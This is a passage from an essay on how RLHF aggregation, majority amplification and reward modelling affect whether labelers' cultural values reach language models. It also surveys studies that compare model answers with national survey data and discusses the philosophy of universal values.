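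But both of those groups differed from Western Europe and North America, and in DICES the zone explained more than average even though the dataset compared India with the United States. If English-language schooling had passed on British or American standards, these gaps should have been small. Schooling may affect how people write more than what offends them. Its effect may also be stronger among people who become labelers than among research participants who merely report good English. A proper test would compare labelers in the same country who went to school in different languages.

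No known study measures how labelers' values differ from those of their compatriots. The surveys of Kenyan workers cover pay and education, and the large datasets compare participants across countries. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) comes closer. Its participants report their own values and, separately, what they believe their community expects, even when they disagree with it. Comparing the two answers could show whether a labeler sees her values as unusual, but she may be wrong about her community, especially if most of her friends are also young graduates in a large city.

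Researchers could, without much difficulty, give labelers in Kenya the same questions that the World Values Survey asks there and compare their answers with those of the whole national sample. This would show how far labelers are from the national average. Comparing them only with Kenyans of the same age and education would show whether people who take this work differ even from others with the same background. Until someone makes these comparisons, a developer that hires labelers in Kenya won't know how many other Kenyans would agree with them.

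## Aggregation: how many judgements become one reward

Premise 4 is that training keeps what the labels record. To test this premise alone, suppose a developer has preference data in which labelers from different countries disagree because of their values. The developer still has to turn thousands of separate choices into one set of scores, then train a model to earn high scores. Both steps can remove differences between labelers, though the result doesn't always match what the majority preferred.

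### From a 60–40 split to one score

In the earlier example, a user's parents want her to turn down a job in another city. Answer A tells her the decision is hers, and answer B suggests finding an arrangement her parents can accept. Suppose 60% of labelers prefer A and 40% prefer B.

The formula given earlier, which links the gap between two scores to the labelers' choices, is known as the Bradley-Terry model. Rearranged, it makes that gap the natural logarithm of the odds:

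score of A − score of B = ln(share who pick A / share who pick B) = ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41

Very different groups of labelers would produce this number:

| Who the labelers are | How often they pick A | Overall share for A |
|---|---|---|
| People who are all mildly unsure | Each picks A 60% of the time | 60% |
| Two groups, each certain | 60% of people always pick A, and 40% never do | 60% |
| Two countries with equal numbers of labelers | 90% in one country, 30% in the other | 60% |

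A model that always gives A will bother nobody much if everyone is mildly unsure, but if people split into two groups that are sure of opposite answers, it gives 40% of them an answer they reject every time. The pooled choices look the same in both cases, so the reward model can't distinguish them, and the formula treats each as one shared preference plus noise.

A developer could tell unsure labelers from certain ones by asking the same people again, since the unsure ones would sometimes change their answers. But OpenAI had only one contractor judge most comparisons, so the record of a contested comparison looks just like the record of an obvious one. Disagreement could show up only as inconsistency across many similar prompts, which the reward model averages out. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that collecting several labels per comparison would help to show where contractors disagree,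 and so where a single model is unlikely to suit them all.

OpenAI must have known which labeler made each comparison, because it sorted comparisons by labeler for the five-group test described earlier. But it trained InstructGPT models of every size with a single reward model, whose input didn't include the labeler's identity.

According to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Anthropic's public dataset of about 169,000 comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness also has only one labeler per prompt, and 28 of its 115 labelers did most of the labeling. PRISM also has one participant per prompt, but it records which participant gave each rating.

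### How training enlarges a majority

How far training pushes the model towards high-scoring answers depends on the weight of the penalty for departing from the original model. The best trade-off between score and penalty has a simple form, which *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) gives in a rearranged version:

odds of A over B after training = odds before training × e^((score of A − score of B) / penalty weight)

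If 60% of the labelers prefer A to B, their odds in favor of A are 1.5 to 1. Suppose the original model gives A and B equally often and the penalty weight is 0.1. Dividing the score difference by 0.1 multiplies it by ten, which raises the odds to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1. The trained model then gives A about 98% of the time, although only 60% of the labelers preferred it.

| Labelers who prefer A | Model gives A, weight 1 | Model gives A, weight 0.1 | Model gives A, weight 0.02 |
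|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 88% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | over 99.9% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.9% |

OpenAI used a weight of 0.02 for InstructGPT. A real model won't match the last column, because the formula describes the end point of perfect training, developers stop well before that, and the reward model's scores are only estimates. But the direction of the effect is well known. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a review of this research, says stronger optimization can further amplify majority views and make a model's answers less diverse.

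The original model's tendencies matter most when labelers are almost evenly split. Suppose the original model gives B 90% of the time and training uses a weight of 0.1. If 51% of labelers prefer A, the trained model still gives B about 86% of the time. If 60% prefer A, it gives A about 87% of the time.

With no penalty, the model would give A every time. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao et al., 2024) calls this preference collapse and proposes a different penalty, which makes the model give answers in the proportions implied by the reward model's scores, here 60% A and 40% B. This keeps the split among labelers but doesn't match answers to users, so someone who would want B still gets A 60% of the time.

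### Hidden differences and the Borda count

With more than two possible answers, the majority's favorite can lose. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies hidden context, which is anything that affects a person's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the labeler's identity or the instructions she followed. The paper proves that ordinary preference learning with hidden context ranks answers by their Borda count, a rule from voting theory. An answer's Borda count is its average win rate against the other answers. The proof assumes unlimited data, with every pair of answers compared equally often, and a reward model that can give any answer any score.

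Suppose a third answer, C, tells the user to turn the job down because her parents want her to. Sixty percent of labelers rank the answers A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Preferred to A by | Preferred to B by | Preferred to C by | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: the decision is yours | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B: find an arrangement | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C: do as your parents wish | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

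B gets the highest score because nobody ranks it last, even though most labelers prefer A. This supports premise 4. The 40% who put family first changed which answer won, and training would pass that change on to the model.

Without C among the answers, A would have won 60% to 40%. Including an answer that nobody ranks first can therefore change whether the minority's preferred answer wins, and labelers don't usually choose which answers they compare.

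The Borda count also ignores how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises school leavers on college admissions and learns from its users' feedback. Most users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students. Suppose 80 of every 100 users each lose one point of benefit when the chatbot mentions the grant, while the other 20 gain 20 points each. Mentioning it produces a net benefit of 320 points, but 80 of every 100 comparisons favor leaving it out.

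Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from such comparisons, however many there are. They add that giving more weight to strong preferences could also be dangerous, since some people have extreme ones. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz and colleagues (2025) describe the result of pooling as the preferences of a "mythical" representative user. They measure the loss as the best achievable average benefit divided by the average benefit the developer achieved. Their guarantees are less pessimistic than those of classical voting theory because they assume that choices are partly random and that people choose more consistently when they care more, so the comparisons contain some information about strength of feeling.

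People can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If the 60% pretended to like C more than B, B's Borda count would fall to 40%, C's would rise to 50%, and A would win with 60%. A labeler paid to follow a rubric has little reason to do this, but people invited to speak for their community might. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) therefore studies rules that give nobody a reason to lie, such as random dictatorship, which picks one person at random and follows that person's preferences.

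These problems arise only for differences that are missing from the reward model's input. If the user writes that she comes from a close Catholic family in Cebu, the reward model can learn to score B higher for prompts like hers. Labelers who recognize what such a prompt implies could teach a model to treat different users differently. InstructGPT's data was nearly all in English, so language gave few clues of this kind. Even when a prompt shows where the user comes from, the input still doesn't include where the labeler comes from.

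### Majority votes and the Malaysian study

When several labelers classify the same passage for safety, a developer may keep only the majority's label. Suppose 40% of the people it could hire would call a passage harmful. With three labelers chosen at random, the majority calls it harmful about 35% of the time. That falls to about 15% with 25 labelers and about 2% with 101. Hiring more people from the same mix of countries therefore makes the minority's view less likely to become the label.

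*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) reports a related problem at the boundary between hateful and merely offensive posts in HateXplain, a social media dataset. Its results suggest that models trained on majority labels are overconfident about posts that divided the labelers. But the evidence covers only one dataset and one family of models, and some of the two-to-one splits may just mean that a labeler misread the post. The paper's claim that the problem extends to reward models is a hypothesis.

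*Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study in Malaysia, opens with the question of when the country became independent. One answer is 1957, when the Federation of Malaya gained independence. Another is 1963, when Malaya joined Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. A person may accept both, but a procedure that keeps one winner will rank the other as worse. Chua and colleagues call this loss of acceptable answers preference-validity compression.

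The prompts were based on topics from Malaysian online forums and other platforms, and three language models answered each one. The final sample had 20 participants, including Malay, Chinese and Indian Malaysians and members of indigenous groups. For each of 107 prompts, three randomly assigned participants marked every answer as acceptable or not. Each participant could accept all three answers or none.

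For 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), at least two answers were each accepted by a majority of the three participants. For these prompts, a developer who kept only the most widely accepted answer would discard at least one other that a majority had also accepted. One prompt, for example, was about using Malay, the national language, in a private company. All three participants accepted an answer with practical advice, and two also accepted one that explained the tension between national identity and business habits.

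The 79% is the share of prompts for which most raters accepted two or more answers, not a measure of how often Malaysians disagree. A prompt counts toward it even if all three raters accepted every answer. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 answers they rated, or 65%. If each rating had independently had a 65% chance of being "acceptable", about 80% of prompts would have had two or more answers that most raters accepted, close to the observed figure. The 79% alone is therefore not evidence that cultural differences explain why people accepted different answers, although some of their written reasons mention such differences.

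Chua and colleagues also didn't train a reward model. A reward model gives the second-best answer a lower score rather than discarding it, and how often the model trained on those scores uses that answer depends on the gap between the scores and the penalty weight. For 44 of the prompts, two or more answers tied for the most acceptances, so any single winner was arbitrary.

The study is more useful as evidence about how developers question labelers. In 70% of cases, participants accepted more than one answer to a prompt. If they had been ranking answers for a developer, they would have had to put one above the other or declare a tie, and OpenAI dropped ties before training its reward model. Either way, the training data wouldn't show that they found both answers acceptable.

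### A narrow menu of answers

Labelers who compare answers can only choose among the ones they see. A user might write "I'm struggling with a loss", and a devout labeler might want a reply that draws on the user's faith. If all four of the model's replies are secular, she can only pick the kindest. Even if she has no rubric to follow, the data will show which secular reply she found kindest, but not that she wanted a religious one.

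*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, the survey of 15,000 people in five countries described earlier, tested how often this happens. Lily Hong Zhang, Smitha Milli and their colleagues, most of them at Meta, showed each participant 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or a wedding toast, with four answers to each. For most prompts, one answer was balanced, two leaned towards opposite ends of one of the two dimensions on the Inglehart-Welzel map, and the fourth was the default answer from Meta's Llama model. Participants read them in their own languages or, in India, in Hindi or English.

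The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 language models and had another model, GPT-4o, classify the answers. In English, nearly all the answers leaned secular and towards self-expression. Only 41% of participants had preferences at least as secular and as focused on self-expression as the models' lowest scores. The other 59% preferred answers more traditional, or more concerned with security, than the models tended to give. This comparison leaves out cases where people chose the default Llama answer, so it may overstate the difference between people and models.

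When models produced four answers to a prompt, as they might for labelers, only 15% of the sets, averaged across models, included an answer that leaned traditional, and 30% included one that leaned towards survival values. A labeler with traditional views would therefore have no traditional answer to choose for about 85% of prompts, and would have to decide on other grounds.

Preferences were spread in much the same way in all five countries, so the menu left out some people in every country rather than the whole population of any one. Zhang and colleagues suggest that preferences were similar across countries because the prompts were everyday and non-political. The models' answers also varied by language, and some models gave more traditional and survival-oriented answers in Hindi.

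To test whether better labels could make up for a narrow range of answers, the researchers had GPT-4o act as a labeler who always chose the answer to each PRISM prompt that better fitted a given value, such as tradition. They then trained Llama models on its choices. With PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 models, one small Llama became only slightly more traditional. GPT-4o judged its answers more traditional than those of the untrained version 56% of the time, when 50% would mean no change. When the available answers differed more in their values, the figure was 81%.

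The researchers got more varied answers simply by asking one model to write four at once that represent diverse values. The share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%. They used this technique, negatively correlated sampling, to build a dataset called Community Alignment. It has 233,319 comparisons, two thirds of them in languages other than English, from 3,603 people in the same five countries. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so the dataset records their disagreements. Labelers were instructed to rely on their own opinions and to ignore what the company might value. But they all had to know some English, which leaves out many people in four of the five countries.

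Labelers can also widen the range of answers being compared by writing answers themselves. InstructGPT's labelers began by writing answers, and most of the answers they later compared came from models trained on that writing. If they had written many traditional replies, the models would probably have produced more of them.

### Methods that keep groups apart

Developers don't have to pool everyone's judgements. Ali and colleagues (2026, cited in Chua and colleagues) found that who the labelers are and how developers handle disagreement can both change how a model behaves. Some cultural differences can therefore survive training, and several methods aim to preserve more of them.

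The simplest method is to give some labelers more weight. Ouyang and colleagues suggest this for text that disproportionately affects a minority group. In the 60–40 example, counting each of the minority's choices one and a half times would make the sides equal and reduce the score difference to zero. The developer has to know who belongs to the minority and decide how much extra weight is fair.

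A developer can instead train a separate reward model for each group, so that one scores A higher and another scores B higher. It then needs a rule for combining their scores. MaxMin-RLHF trains the model to maximize the reward of whichever group it serves worst. If one group gives A one point and B none, and the other does the reverse, the model does best under this rule by giving each answer half the time, whether the groups split 60–40 or 95–5. This strongly protects small groups, but only if the method has identified them as groups.

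Some methods model each labeler separately. Few labelers make enough comparisons to train a reward model of their own, so *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) learns a handful of shared scoring functions and a set of weights for each labeler. If one function rewards independence and another rewards family harmony, a labeler in Manila might have weights of 0.3 and 0.7, while her neighbor has 0.7 and 0.3. These personal reward models become candidates for a simulated jury that evaluates the AI's answers.

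Siththaranjan and colleagues give each answer a range of scores instead of a single one. An answer that often beats excellent answers but also often loses to poor ones probably divides people, so it gets a wide range. They tested this on Anthropic's dataset, in which labelers had judged some comparisons for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, but the reward model had no information about which was which. In one version of the method, the answers themselves accounted for 89% of the variation in scores when the model was trained on the helpfulness data alone, and 77% on the harmlessness data alone. On the combined data this fell to 53%, which suggests that a factor hidden from the model was affecting the labelers' choices.

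They also ranked each answer by the low end of its range, which penalizes answers that divide people. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into doing harm, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time. Another version of their method did so 13% of the time but was slightly less accurate about helpfulness. The hidden difference in this test was between two sets of instructions, so the method detected a mixture of standards rather than cultures. It could flag cultural disagreement in the same way, but it wouldn't show which labelers disagreed or whose view the model should follow.

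InstructGPT's published pipeline used none of these methods, and the paper mentions weighting only as something a developer may want to do. The paper is from 2022, so it is weak evidence about current models. The newer papers mostly test their ideas on public datasets and describe them as proposals, so they don't show what companies do privately. To show that its training preserves differences between labelers, a developer would have to publish how many people judged each comparison and what it did when they disagreed.

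## Whether trained models resemble the countries where labelers live

Developers rarely publish those details, but outsiders can give a finished model the same survey questions that people in many countries have answered. If labelers passed their home countries' values on to a model, its answers should become more like those of people in those countries as training goes on.

### Comparing a model's answers with a country's

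Researchers can read off the probability that a model assigns to each answer, tell it to pick one, or ask what percentage of people would choose each. They then measure how far the model's spread of answers is from the country's. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, use this formula:

agreement = average over all questions of (1 − distance / (number of options − 1))

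The distance is the average number of steps people would have to move along the answer scale to turn one distribution of answers into the other. Suppose a question has four options, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". In one country, 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of people choose them, in that order, while the model gives 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. People would have to move one step on average, out of a possible three, so agreement is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67.

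A model that gave each option 25% would score 0.83 with the same country, even though it favors none of them. A score of 0.8 therefore doesn't mean that a model shares 80% of a country's values. The scores are useful for comparing one country with another, or the same model before and after training.

The other common method converts the answers to ten survey questions into a point on the Inglehart-Welzel map. Researchers do this for both models and countries, then measure the distance between the points.

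### Nine open models at several stages of training

Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, compared models' answers before and after chat training with those of people in the United States, China, Jordan, Brazil, Nigeria, Germany and Australia. They used 245 questions from cross-national surveys. The nine models were Meta's Llama 2, an early model from Mistral, and seven made by training those two further. Four of the nine were finished chatbots. The researchers calculated how much more closely each model agreed with Americans than with people in each of the other countries.

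| Country compared with the United States | American lead in Llama 2 | American lead in Llama 2 Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 0.3 points | 4.5 points |
| China | 1.4 points | 3.1 points |
| Nigeria | −2.5 points | 3.5 points |

The minus sign means that Llama 2 originally agreed more with Nigerians than with Americans. All the models started that way, and all agreed more with Americans by the end. The American lead over Germany and Australia did not change significantly.

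Only one of the four chatbots, Llama 2 Chat, learned from human feedback, so this result is weaker evidence than it seems against the idea that models take on their labelers' values. The other three, Tülu 2, Starling and Zephyr, learned from GPT-4's judgements of answers. A model can therefore move towards American opinion without any labeler ranking its answers. GPT-4 had itself learned from human feedback, so labelers may have influenced these three models indirectly.

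Even the Llama 2 Chat result can't be attributed to labelers' rankings. Meta hadn't released the intermediate model between the two main stages of chat training, so Ryan and colleagues couldn't separate the effect of imitating example answers from that of human feedback. They also note that most human preference datasets since InstructGPT's come without information about who the labelers were. The study's seven countries did not include Kenya, India or the Philippines, so it could not have found a shift towards them.

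A second experiment in the same study tested whether a reward model's preferences carry over to the model it trains. Ryan and colleagues collected 554 questions about countries from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag, and had Starling's reward model score 181 countries as answers. It scored the United States above all but one of the other countries (99.4%). Its ranking closely resembled the one Americans gave in a 2017 Gallup poll, with a correlation of 0.93.

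Starling, the chatbot trained with that reward model, ranked countries much as the original Mistral model did, not as the reward model did. Ryan and colleagues conclude that if such questions don't come up in preference training, the model's earlier opinions remain. This is a problem for premise 4, that training keeps what the labels record, because a reward model may learn an attitude from its data that the finished model never picks up.

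### From the early GPT models to those of 2026

In the best-known study placing chatbots on the cultural map, Tao and colleagues (2024) compared five GPT models with 107 countries and found that all five models were close to English-speaking and Protestant European countries (described in Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026, *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*). Tao and colleagues attributed this to the training data. They also tried telling the models to answer as someone from a given country, which improved the match for 71–81% of countries in later GPT versions (according to Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026, *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*).

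Nguyen and Ahmad repeated the exercise with 12 models and 88 countries. Two models refused too many questions to have a position. The other ten all landed in the self-expression half of the map, wherever their developers were based. Some of the positions were:

| Model | Developer's home | Self-expression score | Secular score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | United States | 3.66 | 0.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | United States | 1.28 | 0.39 |
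| Mistral-7B | France | 3.66 | −1.51 |
| Yi-6B | China | 3.28 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | China | 3.38 | −0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | China | 1.81 | 3.96 |

The larger Qwen model is about 0.8 units from GPT-4o and 4.8 units from the smaller Qwen model, so the developer's country is a poor predictor of a model's position.

Other studies also find no tendency for models to resemble their developer's country. Czolgowski and Iyasele gave models from the United States, Poland and China descriptions of people from those countries and compared the models' answers with real survey responses. No model did best on its own country, and the match between the Chinese model, Qwen3-4B, and Chinese respondents was the worst of any pairing of model and country. The models differed in size as well as origin, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of origin.

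Liu, Kaneko and Chu compared the answers of eight models, including GPT-5 and two from the Chinese company DeepSeek, with those of people in 66 countries and regions on 144 questions. DeepSeek-R1's answers were closest to those from the United States (0.897) and Chile (0.895), and furthest from those from Egypt (0.786) and Myanmar (0.788). Its answers were also close to those from Slovakia and Mongolia, neither of which is a known centre of data labeling.

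That closeness may have little to do with the model. Liu, Kaneko and Chu also averaged people's answers across all the countries, and that average matched Chile, Slovakia and Mongolia even better than DeepSeek-R1's answers did. A country whose people give fairly typical answers will look similar to almost any model that avoids extremes. A country that supplies many labelers could resemble a model for the same reason.

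Asking a model to answer as someone in a particular job changes its cultural position somewhat. In *Occupational Prompting Reveals Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, Eren, Brennen and colleagues (2026) had five open models, including Llama 4 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS, answer as people in 234 occupations. The models' average answers for most fields of work stayed around Protestant Europe and neighbouring Western regions, while those for accounting, insurance and security moved towards the Confucian zone.

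The newest results show a sharper contrast between what models assume by default and what they know about particular countries. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Qwen3.6-Plus and Gemini 3.6 Flash. Their 40 countries included India, Nigeria and the Philippines. They asked each model how "a population of adults" would answer, first without naming a country and then with the country named. Without a name, the models' answers were on average 0.49 to 0.62 units from the countries' real positions. With one, the distance fell to between 0.15 and 0.24. (These units are larger than Nguyen and Ahmad's, because the two studies scale the map differently.)

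Placing every country at the centre of the map would have given an average error of only 0.40 units, so the models' picture of people in general is skewed. Even when the country was named, three of the four models placed countries too far towards self-expression; Gemini did not. The largest errors were mostly in East and Southeast Asia, with Thailand's position off by 0.40 units.

A model can know what most Filipinos would say without giving advice that reflects it. It could learn what they would say from books and news about the Philippines, without any Filipino labelers. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between GPT-5.4's answers and those of people in different countries. Telling the model which country its user came from reduced the gap only from 0.343 to 0.336, while asking it to predict how someone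 from that country would answer reduced it to 0.270. Kenya and India were among the countries where asking for a prediction helped most. People's answers in those countries clearly differed from the models' usual ones, especially on social values such as religion. This is some evidence that models don't by default answer like people in Kenya and India, two of the main labeling countries.

Studies differ on whether asking questions in a country's own language brings models' answers closer to those of its people. Liu, Kaneko and Chu found that it did in more than 82% of cases, including those that combined it with other instructions. For GPT-5 and China, agreement rose from 0.835 to 0.860. But Wedgwood and colleagues found that changing only the language made the match slightly worse for three of four models. Liu, Kaneko and Chu had models state a percentage for every option, which Wedgwood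 and colleagues did not. Wedgwood and colleagues also compared the answers in each language with those of everyone interviewed in it, so their Arabic results pooled several countries.

### Other explanations for the mismatch

For most of these models, nobody outside the company knows where the labelers live, so it isn't clear which country the model should resemble. Some labelers are American, and they may be part of the reason a model sounds American. Even if a developer published its labelers' countries and the model resembled none of them, there would be several possible reasons.

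One influence on a model's values is the text it learns from before any labeler is involved. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examines ten reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. Each model scored single words as answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama models gave relatively high scores to words about personal achievement and freedom, and the Gemma models to words about love and relationships. In earlier work on two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data, the Llama version scored "Freedom" highest and the Gemma version scored "Love" highest.

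Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the underlying models before chat training. It persisted when they trained their own reward models with identical data and settings. Two developers who start from different underlying models could therefore buy the same labels from the same people and get reward models with different values. The labels might record the labelers' values accurately (premise 3), while training lets values already in the underlying model compete with them (premise 4).

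The example answers that a model imitates early in chat training also affect the positions it takes. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, tracked the positions of Llama and Qwen models on subjects such as immigration and abortion. Training a small Llama on real people's conversations with GPT-3.5 made it 38 points more likely to stay neutral on immigration. Training it instead on a set of machine-written examples made it 15 points more likely to support immigration.

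Preference training usually changed these positions less. In common preference datasets, the chosen and rejected answers tend to take the same side, so choosing between them teaches a model little about which side to take. Bhatia and colleagues call the changes minimal, which seems too strong, because one method made supportive answers on climate change 27 points more likely. Preference training could also change a model's positions when they built pairs of answers that clearly differed in values. Labelers who write example answers, as InstructGPT's did, may therefore influence a model's values more than labelers who only rank answers.

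A rubric could also cause the mismatch by keeping local opinions out of the labels. In the compliance model described earlier, if the rubric is complete and labelers mostly follow it, labels from different countries differ only slightly. That difference might not show up in a survey of the finished model.

Selection has a different effect, because labels may reflect what labelers think and still not match the views of their countries. More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions contributed to the open dataset described in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025). But the project chose people for its specialist parts because they had a relevant degree, had worked as software engineers or were fluent in a particular language, and it gave them standard guidelines. Researchers use surveys to compare a model with a country's whole adult population. A model that had learned the views of Kenyan graduates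 in their twenties could still look far from Kenyan adults as a whole.

The mismatch may also come partly from the survey. Nguyen and Ahmad asked their ten questions in neutral, friendly and combative tones. Changing the tone alone moved one model by 2.4 units, about the distance between some countries. In 42% of the combinations of model and question that they could score, rewording and chance caused more variation than there was between models. The finding that models lean towards self-expression held despite this variation, but a claim that a model is nearer to Sweden than to Canada probably wouldn't.

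Surveys also ask about topics that labelers may never have seen in their work. Few of InstructGPT's prompts called for a moral judgement. If Ryan and colleagues are right that preference training doesn't change a model's opinions on topics it doesn't cover, the model's answers about national pride or abortion may be poor evidence of what labelers taught it about giving advice.

A mismatch shouldn't change anyone's mind by much, because so much else shapes a model's answers. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that labelers' home values do or don't reach a model. She expects a mismatch 70% of the time if those values reach the model and 90% of the time if they don't. Seeing a mismatch should raise her probability that they don't from 50% to about 56%. A match would also be ambiguous, since a model can learn about a country from text.

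### Crossing two groups of labelers with two rubrics

An experiment could separate most of these causes. Researchers would start with one base model and the same prompts and candidate answers about family decisions. They would recruit labelers in Nairobi and Warsaw. Half of each group, chosen at random, would follow rubric 1, which puts the user's own choice first, and the other half would follow rubric 2, which rewards answers that take the family's wishes seriously. Researchers would then train four copies of the base model in the same way, each on one of the four resulting sets of labels.

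With invented numbers, this is how often each model might suggest a compromise when new users describe a conflict with their parents:

| Labelers | Rubric 1 | Rubric 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nairobi | 34% | 62% |
| Warsaw | 30% | 58% |

Changing the rubric makes a 28-point difference, compared with 4 points for changing the labelers. All four models have the same underlying text and test questions, so those can't explain either difference. This applies the earlier exchange test to the finished models.

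In this experiment, researchers would have to train several models for each combination before taking a 4-point difference seriously, because training the same model twice can give slightly different results. The candidate answers would have to differ in values, because Bhatia and colleagues' results suggest that the labels would otherwise teach the model little. A third condition without a rubric would show whether the two groups disagree without one. The researchers could address selection by adding the World Values Survey comparison proposed earlier.

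Published experiments that do all of this are hard to find, but some do part of it. *CARE* (2025) compares a Llama model tuned on general preference data with one tuned on people's preferences about culture. It is about how well models know different cultures, and the two datasets differ in more than who made the judgements. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025), the work by Ali and colleagues mentioned earlier, covers both who the labelers are and how developers handle their disagreements. Handling disagreements is separate from the rubric because it happens after people have given their labels.

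The most tightly controlled comparison is by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* They took American survey questions whose majority answers differed between two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans. They then trained three base models on 11 mixtures of the two groups' answers, ranging from 100% one group to 100% the other in steps of 10%.

The models reflected the mix of groups whose answers they were trained on, but exaggerated it. On reworded training questions, they agreed with a group that supplied most of the answers more than its share of those answers would predict. On new questions, they shifted in the same direction, but less. When the researchers had a model reason before answering, its agreement with each group stayed roughly proportional to that group's share of the answers.

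This is good evidence that training can pass on a difference between groups when the labels contain one, as premise 4 requires. But the conditions were unusually favourable. The researchers built the labels from each group's majority answers, so no labeler had to interpret a rubric, and everyone in a group appeared to agree. Every question in the training data also divided the groups, while ordinary preference data is mostly about other things. Both groups were American, so the experiment can't show how large a difference labelers from two countries would produce.

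Liu, Xu and colleagues also tested whether later training could undo a preference. After a second round of training to imitate balanced answers, models again agreed about equally with both groups. Direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model, mostly left the earlier preference in place when the pairs were balanced. Adding labelers from new countries late in training may therefore change a model less than the new mix of labelers suggests.

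Smaller models that learned ordinary tasks from a model with a preference for one group picked up that preference, even though the training material contained no explicit opinion questions. Many developers train models on other models' answers, so a survey of one chatbot may partly measure the influence of people who labeled data for a different one.

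## Agreement among labelers as evidence of universal values

Even if a model adopted exactly what its labelers preferred, other people might not share those preferences. Premise 5 is that values which survive labeling and training are universal. Agreement among labelers is the obvious evidence for this. If people in Nairobi, Manila and Mumbai all prefer the same answer, the preference doesn't seem to belong to any one culture. How strongly their agreement supports the premise depends on what "universal" means and why they agreed.

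### Held, acceptable or valid everywhere

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether his family should tell his grandmother that her cancer is terminal, and the chatbot answers that she has a right to know. Some families would expect the doctor to speak to the relatives first and let them decide what she hears. Someone who calls the right to know universal could mean any of these claims:

| Sense | Claim | What would count against it |
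|---|---|---|
| Held everywhere | People in every society believe that patients have a right to know | A society where most people think the family should decide |
| Acceptable everywhere | People in every society could endorse this right, for reasons of their own | A group that still has good reasons to reject it after hearing the case for it |
| Valid everywhere | Patients have this right, whatever anyone believes | A good argument that they don't |

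A belief can be common to all societies and still be wrong. Gabriel (2020) points out in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* that people in the past accepted serious injustices, and that people today may be making similar errors.

Gabriel, a philosopher, mainly looks for principles that people with different beliefs could all endorse for their own reasons. John Rawls called this kind of agreement an overlapping consensus. One candidate is human rights, which some people support because they consider human life sacred, others because they see rights as a contract between citizens and the state, and others because rights have proved a good way to reduce harm. Gabriel doesn't think developers should look for the true moral theory and build it into AI. Even someone who had found it probably couldn't persuade everyone else by evidence and reason, so building it in would mean imposing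 it on them.

Preference data don't establish such a consensus, even though they record what people chose and the consensus doesn't depend on why. A labeler who follows a rule has shown only that she can apply it. She may think the rule is unfair and follow it because she needs the job. Gabriel also wants principles that people still endorse after seeing them in practice, and a label doesn't show whether the labeler would endorse the finished model.

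He also warns that shared words can act as "placeholders" that hide disagreement. He cites Jobin and colleagues, who examined 84 documents on AI ethics and found convergence on five principles, including privacy, transparency, and justice and fairness. The documents differed over what these principles meant and how to apply them, and few came from Africa, Central Asia, or South and Central America. Labeling under a detailed rubric has the opposite problem, because labelers can agree about every case and still disagree about whether the principle behind the rubric is right.

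People also agree most easily on values that guide few decisions. Gabriel notes that protections against violence have wide support but give no guidance in many situations, whereas rights to goods and services would guide more decisions but have much less support. Labelers in every country would probably reject an answer that helps someone plan a murder. Their opposition to murder may well be a universal value in all three senses, but it doesn't settle what a chatbot should say about the grandmother.

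### Disagreement and moral truth

Disagreement between labelers in two countries about the grandmother does not by itself show that no answer can be valid in both. Philosophers have argued about this inference since antiquity. Its best-known modern defender, J. L. Mackie, thought that there are no moral facts, and he used the variety of moral codes as part of his case. But even he accepted that this conclusion doesn't follow directly from the variety, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021). Scientists also disagree, and people don't infer from this that there are no scientific facts.

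Mackie thought the moral case was different because people's moral codes reflect how they live. On his account, people approve of monogamy because they live in monogamous societies, not the other way round. The encyclopedia's objection is that this could be true whether or not there are moral facts. People might absorb their views from their surroundings and still be right or wrong.

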